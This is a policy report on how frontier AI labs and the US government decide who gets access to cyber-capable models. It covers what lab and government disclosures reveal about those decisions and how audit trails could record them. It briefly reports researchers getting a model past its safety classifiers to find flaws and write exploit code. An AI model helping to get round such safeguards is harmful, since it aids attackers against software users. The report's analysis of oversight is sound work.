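# Transparency Reports and Audit Trails for Decisions on Access to Frontier AI Models

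## How access to the strongest AI models is restricted, and what drift toward exclusive control means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. During 2026, the companies that build these models began to offer some of them, or some of their abilities, only to people and organisations they had vetted. The usual reason is security, since a model that can find and repair software flaws can also help an intruder exploit them. Since June 2026, the US government has also been involved in deciding who gets access.

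Transparency reports and audit trails let outsiders examine decisions about who gets access. In a transparency report, whoever decides on access regularly publishes totals, such as the number of applicants refused. An audit trail is the full, ordered record of individual decisions, from which a reviewer can reconstruct what happened. Both respond to the worry that a limit imposed for safety could become a privilege for friends of the people who administer it, without outsiders noticing.

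### Hosted access and capability tiers

Developers can choose who uses a model through hosted access, which keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receive answers. Every request comes from an account, which the developer can refuse, limit or cut off. With open-weight models, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release some of their models this way.

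Control over accounts lets a developer create capability tiers, which are levels of access defined by the model and functions a holder may use. A holder is anyone with access at that tier, including the developer itself. A developer can create tiers by withholding a model from most customers or by giving everyone the same model behind different safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took the second approach in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. As a safety margin, Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many requests that are probably harmless. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only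 a small number of vetted partners received it. For a security engineer, the tiers differ mainly in how often the model declines to help.

Those partners belonged to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had started in April 2026 around an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. Glasswing gave defenders a head start with it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The page also mentions over 40 other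 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants reach the model through Anthropic's own API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so no partner needs a copy of the weights. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work.

Glasswing is a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted parties a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has run its own programme since February 2026, first as Trusted Access for Cyber and later as part of Daybreak, its line of cybersecurity products. It accepts applications. At the end of November 2026, it offered two tiers above the standard one, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and OpenAI's help page for the programme explains what each unlocks. "Reduced refusals" means the model turns down fewer security requests.

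| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users inside a Red-approved organisation | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
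| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals may apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved businesses, though OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals have it "as an exception". Reviewers consider the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. After approval, one of the customer's administrators must still turn on the reduced refusals, and the customer may not extend them to its own clients.

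Each of these steps is an access decision, meaning any decision to invite, grant, condition, deny, move between tiers, suspend or revoke access. How a programme recruits affects what can be counted later. An applicant whom OpenAI turns down receives a refusal, but when a developer recruits by invitation, there is no record of the organisations it didn't invite.

### The US government as a decider

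Until the summer of 2026, the companies made these decisions alone. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to select those partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also gives outside parties no right enforceable in court, so a company left off a partner list could not sue under it.

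Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, reports that the company shut off both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could disable them worldwide within hours, but it could not separate users by nationality, which it had never collected.

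The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same tasks, but it ran that test itself and had a great deal at stake in the result. The company also says that evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, agreed that its safeguards were very strong. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which by its account blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

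The government eased the restriction in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had found safeguards adequate "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions were to get access, but Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, noted that it was unclear which ones. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick said on X that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The directive had grown out of concern about a bypass of safeguards, but "alignment" with national interests is a much broader criterion,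 and outsiders cannot tell from the word which condition Anthropic had met.

OpenAI went through something similar, but before release. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy had asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The preview opened the next day. Accounts differ on who chose the participants. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies involved, and Quartz (2026)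 reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer. A dated record naming the decider would have settled whether OpenAI only told the government about the list or needed its consent. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

On 17 July CNBC reported, in an article that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the White House had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access. A White House official denied that it approves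 releases, called all engagement voluntary and said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The denial contradicts the report only in part, because the government could approve no releases and still have a say in which companies get a preview. The June order openly provides for the government to help select partners, and the two sides dispute whether that help amounts to a veto. In August the administration settled the voluntary framework with the leading developers but did not publish it.

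### The case for restriction

Developers would not need to vet users if a model could help every defender and refuse every attacker, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have built one. OpenAI says that defensive and offensive security work can look alike at first. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, is probably out of reach for any developer at present. A hospital's security team and an anonymous account may type the same request, so the user's identity is useful evidence of its purpose.

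Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported its finding that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Such speed gives defenders less time to fix a disclosed flaw before attackers exploit it. Giving the people who maintain operating systems, banks and networks access a few months early is a reasonable response. Tiered access also allows stricter safeguards on the public version, because these maintainers avoid the false alarms that such safeguards cause.

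Independent analysts agree with much of this. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, accepts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts, controlling their working environment and managing liability. It traces the practice back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that people could study each version before the next came out. Anthropic also supports a role for government, even though the June directive affected it. It wrote in its statement protesting against the directive that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it does so through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

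### The case that deciders answer to nobody

Most critics do not object to access tiers as such. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and with what recourse for people whose access is restricted. It notes that each laboratory has settled these questions ad hoc, and that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have. It contrasts the American order, which rests on a classified threshold, with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office a published statutory basis for demanding access to models. The European power may be just as intrusive, but companies subject to it can read the rules.

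*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, takes the criticism further. It argues that the June directive showed other developers what might happen if they refused, and so turned a voluntary framework into a licence in all but name. It warns that an administration could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, leave out the other's, and keep both choices secret. This example is hypothetical, and the article documents no case of a partner chosen for its politics. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Its claim is that such a choice is possible, and nothing now in place would reveal it.

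Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, shares that complaint with the administration's opponents on the left. He called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in remarks quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller laboratories told Nolan that they feared a framework that steers customers toward models with government approval. David Sacks, formerly the president's adviser on AI, objected for another reason. He thinks that restricting access will cost the United States its lead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Better records of access decisions would not answer his objection, which would stand even if every decision were scrupulously fair, but they would bear directly on what RUSI and the Center for American Progress are asking for.

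### Safety restriction, exclusive control and drift

The two cases describe different outcomes possible under the same rules. A *safety restriction* is a limit on access that depends on the risk of misuse and loosens as that risk falls. *Exclusive control* means that access depends on commercial or political ties to the people who decide, whatever reason they give. *Drift* is gradual movement from safety restriction to exclusive control.

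These definitions are based on the conditions for access, not on how many people have it or what the people in charge sincerely believe. A programme with 20 holders may be a safety restriction, while one with 2,000 may be exclusive control if they are the developer's best customers. A safety restriction ought to loosen as risk falls, which can happen because safeguards improve, because defenders have patched the flaws that a model can find, or because the same ability has become available elsewhere and withholding it no longer protects anyone. Anthropic followed this pattern when it tied wider access to its Mythos-class models to the building of sufficient safeguards, then released Fable 5 behind new classifiers two months after the April announcement. The version with fewer safeguards stayed with selected partners, and Anthropic was working on a more standardised scheme for vetted users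 with no clear timeline.

CNBC wrote in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in performance. If an openly available model also matched them in hacking skill, continuing to restrict those two would need a new justification. But general performance is a poor guide to hacking skill, and RUSI judged in June that closed models still had an advantage in the hardest kinds of exploitation.

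Access can drift toward exclusive control without anyone intending it. A reviewer can vet a company more quickly if colleagues already do business with it. A criterion such as the ability to strengthen the wider ecosystem seems sensible, but large incumbents will meet it more easily than start-ups. Access holders have little reason to press for an end to their advantage. RUSI observes that being a trusted partner may be commercially more valuable than not being one, and that offering the government early access can give a laboratory an advantage in procurement. Each of these pressures is weak in any one case, but they can all push toward exclusive control for years.

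An outsider can learn little from a single access decision about why it was made. Amazon runs infrastructure that a great many other businesses depend on, and its researchers found the weakness in Fable 5, so any programme concerned with defence would want it as a member. It also sells Anthropic computing capacity and resells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud, so a programme that rewarded business partners would want it just as much. Its place among the Glasswing launch partners fits both explanations, and both may be true. Refusals are no easier to interpret. If a small foreign security firm were refused for inadequate controls, the file would look the same whether the controls really were inadequate or a reviewer wanted to keep out a rival of an existing holder, because the reviewer writes the reason in both cases. The June directive has two possible explanations as well, since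 officials had a report of a bypass and the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

Unless a leaked message reveals the motive, a single access decision usually can't show whether risk or an applicant's connections determined the outcome, because most decisions are about equally likely under either explanation. Patterns across many decisions can help distinguish the two. If risk governs access, applicants with similar security and purposes should fare alike whether or not they buy cloud services from a particular company, and the conditions of entry should ease as safeguards improve. If connections govern access, connected applicants should do better than equally safe applicants without connections, and the list should stay closed, or open only to other connected applicants, after the original danger has passed.

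Four kinds of data would help outsiders look for such patterns. Counts of grants and denials, broken down by type of applicant and stated reason, would show who is being refused and why. Waiting times would show whether deciders exclude applicants without refusing them, by leaving applications unanswered until the advantage of early access has gone. Appeal outcomes would show whether anyone reconsiders refusals and how often a second reader finds the original decision wrong. Outsiders could also compare a register of who has access to each capability tier, and when they gained and lost it, with the deciders' investors, suppliers, customers and political allies.

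## What developers and governments disclose about access today

Outsiders looking for such patterns can find criteria for some programmes, a few rounded participant numbers, and almost nothing on refusals, waiting or appeals. The table covers Anthropic's two programmes, OpenAI's programme and the US government's list of trusted partners. "Partly published" means the decider, or someone writing about the programme, has given some of the information. "Not found" means the announcements, help pages and news reports used for that row do not contain the information, though the decider may have given it elsewhere. The last column gives the dates of those documents.

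| Programme | Criteria | Applications | Grants | Denials | Waiting time | Appeals | Named holders | Documents dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Partly published | Not found | Partly published: about 50, then about 150 more selected | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly published: 11 launch partners | April to June 2026 |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, new version) | Published for the two lower tiers | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | October 2026 |
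| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Partly published: factors, no thresholds | Not found | Partly published: an aim of "thousands" of people and "hundreds" of teams | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | April to June 2026 |
| Trusted partners (US government) | Not found | Not found | Partly published: roughly 100 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | August 2026 |

### Participant numbers without a denominator

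Glasswing has the fullest numbers of the four. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview from early April, and on 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more. Anthropic had selected these 150, but each still had to meet its security requirements before getting the model, and the announcement gives neither the requirements nor a timetable. So at most about 200 organisations had the model that June, and the true figure may have been much closer to 50.

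Even an exact count of partners would not show how selective Anthropic was without the number of suitable organisations that wanted to join. If 210 had wanted to join, 200 places would suggest fairly open access, but if 20,000 had, Anthropic's method of choosing would matter a great deal. The closest available figure is Anthropic's forecast that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If that means 200,000, then 200 partners are one in a thousand. This ratio gives some indication of unmet need, but it doesn't show who asked to join and didn't get in.

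Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of the new partners could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Like OpenAI's ecosystem criterion, this test favours large organisations. Anthropic also wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but it did not say whether existing partners influenced the choice of new ones. If they did, a record of who proposed each new partner would be among the more useful disclosures for outsiders.

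In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* described a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers: Defense, for work such as incident response; Red Team, which adds authorised attacks on a client's systems and accepts only organisations; and Specialized, for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight control. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reported that Defense requires an identity check and a subscription, while Red Team requires business verification, phishing-resistant logins, and controlled credentials. It also reported that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of the Specialized tier.

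The new scheme discloses its criteria better, since security teams can now read the requirements for the two lower tiers and apply. It may disclose less about participant numbers. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, and neither report gives a participant count for any tier. Unless Anthropic publishes one, outsiders will lose their only series of counts, which had two data points.

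OpenAI's figures are less precise. In April the company said that it was scaling up Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams defending critical software, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. That was the size OpenAI wanted the programme to reach, and it doesn't show how many people it had admitted. The programme had begun with automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they were defenders, which existing participants could apply to join. A single total would therefore count a person in the lowest tier the same as one with access to the most permissive model.

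OpenAI probably holds most of the information needed for a better account of its access decisions. According to the June version of its help page, applicants might have to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and the work they wanted to do. OpenAI could sort those answers by type of applicant and outcome to produce a table of grants and denials. On the same page, it gave no processing time and no way for applicants to contest a rejection. It did tell approved customers that if the model still blocked a legitimate request, they should send the support team the exact message, the time and the request's identification number.

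Outsiders could do some of the checking themselves if developers named the organisations with access. Anthropic's Glasswing page names eleven launch partners, about one in eighteen of the organisations it had selected by June. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* described the Indian organisations in the programme as undisclosed. CNBC reported in July, in an article reprinted by ChinaTechNews, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major enterprise customers among those with access. Outsiders would want to examine these commercial ties, but eleven names are too few for that. They are also a poor sample, because a company launching a programme has good reason to name its best-known partners first.

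### The government's list and the framework behind it

The government has disclosed the least. In the opinion piece *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August and noted that no eligibility criteria were public. De Mooy called the list the "least examined and potentially the most consequential feature" of the whole process. This may be the same group as the "more than 100" companies and institutions that officials had cleared for Mythos 5 in late June. It is unclear whether the list also included the roughly 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview.

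A figure of 100 is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know who was eligible, whether organisations could apply, or whether officials rejected any. Companies seem no better informed than the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which covers the "trusted partner" programme, described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". That demand makes it more important to know how many organisations were eligible or applied. If companies badly want a place and can't find out how to get one, those who already know the right officials have an advantage.

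The rules that might clear this up are secret. The administration finished the voluntary review framework by its 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. People familiar with a 4 August briefing told Semafor that officials had informed a few technology firms that the framework would stay private. The officials also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it. Semafor also reported a worry within the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

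Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the political left and right wanted the framework's text released, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. CBS News found on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text. It remained unpublished on 13 October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not establish: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

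The order classifies the process for measuring cyber abilities. One argument for some of this secrecy is that a detailed public account of what the government tests for might help people defeat the tests. The White House has not made that argument to Semafor, which received no reply when it asked for the reasons. De Mooy responds that in export control, the government has long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its own methods of assessment classified. Eligibility criteria for trusted partners seem even easier to release than technical thresholds, since they describe the organisations that get a model and reveal nothing about what the model can do.

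De Mooy also wrote that, only days after the president signed the order, the administration had reportedly told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, outsiders would have neither the rule nor the official assessments they would need to judge whether a restriction still reflects the risk.

Developers and governments disclose so little that outsiders have had to reconstruct waiting times from news events. De Mooy counts nineteen days for the shutdown of Anthropic's models and two weeks for the restricted rollout of GPT-5.6. Both figures measure how long a model stayed closed to the public, not how long any one organisation waited for an answer. Individual waiting times would perhaps be more revealing, since two companies could have applied on the same day and heard back a month apart.

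### Account bans and reversals

Anthropic publishes regular figures on one kind of access decision, account bans. Its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages on how the company manages risk, opened in early 2025. In the launch post, Anthropic promised periodic numbers on banned accounts, appeals, successful appeals, child-safety reports and government requests for data. The table combines four editions of the Hub: Anthropic (2025) from February, Anthropic (2025) from August, Anthropic (2026) from January and Anthropic (2026) from July. The last column is calculated by division.

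| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Bans and appeals each rose almost eightfold in the latest half-year, while reversals rose about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic reversed three or four of every hundred appealed bans before 2026 and about eleven in the latest period. Automated enforcement may have made more mistakes as it grew, reviewers may have become more generous, or users who appealed may have had better cases. The Hub gives no reasons for bans and no breakdown by type of account, so an outsider can't choose among these explanations. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from the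 previous period.

In August 2025 Anthropic described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026 the description also covered its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The broader wording might account for part of the rise in bans from 690,000 to 1.45 million, but it can't account for the later rise to 11.4 million because it was already in place.

Despite these gaps, the Hub shows why a denominator is useful. Because it reports the number of appeals alongside the number of reversals, anyone can see that something changed in 2026 and ask the company about it, which isn't possible with Glasswing.

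These figures don't fill the empty columns in the first table, though, because banning a user is a different decision from admitting one to a restricted tier. Anthropic bans an account when it concludes that the user has broken a rule, and the user loses access that was open to almost anyone. An applicant to a restricted tier may have done nothing wrong, and the reviewer has to predict what they would do with a stronger tool. A security firm that Anthropic turned away would keep its ordinary account and wouldn't be counted in the 11.4 million. If Anthropic expelled a Glasswing partner and closed its account, the total might include that partner, but readers couldn't identify it.

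The Hub mentions the access programmes on a page about voluntary commitments. Anthropic (2026) describes the Cyber Verification Program and Glasswing there in a few sentences, giving the launch partners and "over 40 additional organizations". That edition is dated 23 July and does not include the roughly 150 more organizations that the company had announced seven weeks earlier. Anthropic reports on itself every six months but had no routine for keeping its participant count up to date.

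### From platform reports to model reports

Anthropic's choice of numbers follows a template older than the AI industry. Google began publishing counts of government requests for user data in 2010, and social media companies later added figures on the posts and accounts they removed, often after outsiders had documented harm on their services. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires some of this reporting, and it applies to part of Anthropic's business. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers certain features of Claude.ai, including how the company detects violations and how its search provider blocks illegal web addresses. The template suits platforms that host other people's content, which explains why the Hub is much better on bans than on admissions. A social network lets almost everyone in and exercises its power by removing some of them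 later, whereas a trusted-access programme does so by deciding whom to admit.

In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues adapted social media platforms' transparency reports to AI. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others build on, including frontier models. The researchers wanted developers to start reporting regularly while the industry was young, before a scandal forced them to, and they based their design principles on the successes and failures of social media reports. Two of these principles apply directly to access figures. Someone other than the company should decide what goes into the report, and numbers should come with enough context for readers to interpret them. OpenAI's "thousands" meets neither principle, and the Hub follows the second more closely than the first.

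The proposal took its contents from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere use to score developers out of 100 on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Of these topics, use after release is the closest to access. But the index covers everything from data to impact for a company's flagship model, so any question about access could change the total by only a point or two. A developer could therefore score very well without disclosing how many applicants it had refused access to a restricted tier.

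### What happens after an award

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines the public terms of programmes that give academics access to frontier AI, so it addresses disclosure about access more directly than any general index does. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, recorded 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that were open to applications, named researchers as eligible and had public terms. AI laboratories ran six of the ten, universities or consortia ran three, and a public agency ran one. Of the five she dropped, three had passed their deadlines and two offered general cloud credits without mentioning AI.

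Her original hypothesis, that these programmes hid conditions of entry, failed. Nine of the ten stated at least one eligibility condition, and she found only three hidden prerequisites in total. The programmes disclosed less about what happened after entry. Six did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or outcome. She did not count the number of awards as such a measure, because an awarded seat may go unused.

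Two AI-assisted passes coded the documents from the same instructions, without access to each other's answers. Lavinda measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

| Item | First pass | Second pass | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes that admit only certain types of institution | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.00 |
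| Programmes that don't state duration | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Programmes with no measure of use or outcome | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Hidden prerequisites, total | 3 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Programmes that don't assign liability | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.36 |
| Programmes with no clear path from award to intended use | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 |
| Eligibility conditions, total | 54 | 37 | 0.23 |

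The items with low kappa values are less reliable. Two careful readings of the same ten documents produced counts of 54 and 37 conditions, mostly because a long application form can count as one requirement or as many. Other comparisons of access programmes that count criteria are likely to have the same problem. The findings on duration and types of institution are much more reliable. So is the finding on use and outcome, despite its middling kappa, because both readings identified the same three programmes and differed only on finer labels. One of the three, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, was included because it published general statistics on the use of ChatGPT in science. The other two are a University of Toronto award and a Connecticut consortium. None of the six programmes run by the laboratories reported what its own recipients had done with their access.

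Lavinda also followed a single award, her own 25-seat workspace for a scientific team. Her university's policy required staff to contact its technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so she asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. The system issued an automatic ticket, and 18 days later she had received no decision, no request for documents and no indication of who would decide. A provider can therefore record a grant while its intended users are still waiting, though a single case that she both experienced and studied can't show how often this happens. Institutions with procurement staff and existing contracts will presumably get through this stage faster, so institutions that receive the same grant can end up with unequal access.

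She proposes that programmes report five things:

- the share of awards that reach a first substantive use;
- the time from award to first use, separate from the time taken to review the application;
- whether the recipient's institution has cleared the intended work, is still considering it, or has no need to;
- whether the work is still going on after a fixed interval, such as 90 days;
- who is responsible for added participants, restrictions on data and running the workspace.

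Her sample consists of academic programmes, and she did not analyse capability tiers, so the percentages can't be applied to Glasswing or Daybreak. The indicators are still useful for both programmes, because each has a stage at which a grant can stall. OpenAI's customers must switch on reduced refusals after approval, and Glasswing's newer partners had to pass a security check after selection. Anthropic wrote in June that every member of Glasswing's first group had begun using the model at large scale within weeks. In October it credited Glasswing partners with finding about 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, and Punto Informatico reported that only 33 organisations had supplied the data. For the rest of the roughly 200 partners Anthropic had selected, its figures don't show whether they found nothing, didn't answer or never gained access.

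## What an audit trail records and how tampering is detected

A programme can publish refusals or waiting times only if its staff entered each refusal and each date in the audit trail.

In Lantern, a programme invented as an example, the developer sells a public model with standard safeguards and offers two restricted tiers above it. Tier 1 is for defensive work such as checking code for flaws. Tier 2 also lets the holder write working exploits for authorised tests. In the first six months of 2026, Lantern received 400 applications.

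### The events to log

A log that begins with the decision misses everyone who dropped out before it. Lantern's staff would log these events:

- an enquiry, even if the answer was "not at present";
- a nomination or invitation, with the name of whoever proposed the organisation;
- an application, and the date on which it was complete;
- each request for more information, and the reply;
- the decision to grant, grant with conditions or deny;
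- the holder's first use of the tier;
- a move between tiers, a suspension, a revocation or an expiry;
- a withdrawal by the applicant;
- an appeal and its result;
- a change to the programme's own criteria.

Withdrawn applications and changes to the access criteria are easy to leave out of an audit trail. An applicant who gives up after four months without a reply never appears among the refusals unless staff log the withdrawal. Changes to the criteria belong in the same sequence as the other entries because a reviewer needs to know which version applied to each decision. For example, a firm refused in March might have passed under the rules in force in May.

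Most of these events need only a date and a line of text. Only the access decisions among them, where somebody exercised judgment, need a full decision record. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) likewise considers a line in the log sufficient when inspection or a fixed rule settles the matter by itself.

### The fields of a decision record

The table gives the fields and fills them in for Lantern's application number 217, from a small foreign security firm.

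| Field | What goes in it | Record 217 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant type | Sector, size, country | Private security firm, 30 staff, outside the US |
| Route | Application, nomination or invitation | Application through the public form |
| Tier sought | One of the programme's tiers | Tier 2 |
| Stated use | The applicant's purpose, summarised | Authorised attacks on the networks of hospital clients |
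| Risk class, and who assigned it | Low, medium or high; a person or a system | High; reviewer B |
| Outcome | Grant, conditional grant or denial | Denial |
| Reason code, with one supporting fact | A code from the fixed list; a fact about this applicant | Inadequate security controls; 9 of 30 staff accounts lack phishing-resistant login |
| Rule applied | Version and clause of the criteria | Version 3, clause 4 |
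| Conditions | Limits on a grant, or terms for reapplying | May reapply once all 30 accounts comply |
| Decider | Who decided, and who approved | Reviewer B; head of access |
| Dates | Received, complete, decided, notified | 3 March, 10 March, 14 April, 15 April |
| Commercial ties | Links between the decider and the applicant or its rivals | None with the applicant; one of its competitors holds Tier 2 and buys cloud services from the developer |
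| Government request | None, informed, consulted, consent required or directed; agency and date | None |
| What the decision depends on | Facts that would reopen it if they changed | No openly available model matches Tier 2 |
| Route of appeal | Where to object, and on what grounds | Appeals panel, within 30 days, on facts or on the rule |

A reader of record 217 still can't tell whether reviewer B wanted to protect the competitor. But the stated reason now depends on a fact that the firm can dispute, and an inspector can check whether the competitor had phishing-resistant logins on the day it was granted access.

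The field for commercial ties covers the applicant's rivals as well as the applicant, because a decider can favour a customer by keeping its competitors out. This information should come from the developer's billing and investment records, since reviewers may not know it. The record also needs to name whoever assigned the risk class, because any bias in that assignment would carry over into every later comparison between applicants.

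The five values for government requests come from the dispute over the GPT-5.6 preview. On Lantern's form, OpenAI's account would be recorded as "informed" and Axios's as "consent required", so someone would have had to choose between them.

Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, arrives at a similar form by requiring that a reader who has only the record be able to explain the decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. These four uses lead to ten questions, and a record that leaves any of them unanswered fails at least one use. The last two rows of the table come from this list, and ordinary case files often lack both. The row on what the decision depends on matters most for drift. If a reviewer has written down that a refusal rests on the absence of an equivalent open model, the appearance of such a model is a reason to reopen the decision.

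The timing of a record also matters. American courts judge a federal agency's action on the grounds it gave when it acted, and they distrust reasons supplied afterwards. Brandes applies the same principle by flagging any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. The flag depends on a date the decider typed in, so it is better at catching carelessness than fraud.

### Programmes that recruit by invitation

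Lantern takes applications, so each refusal concerns a specific applicant. A developer that invites its partners, as Anthropic did for the launch of Glasswing, refuses nobody, so an accurate log of its decisions would contain only grants and give an approval rate of 100%.

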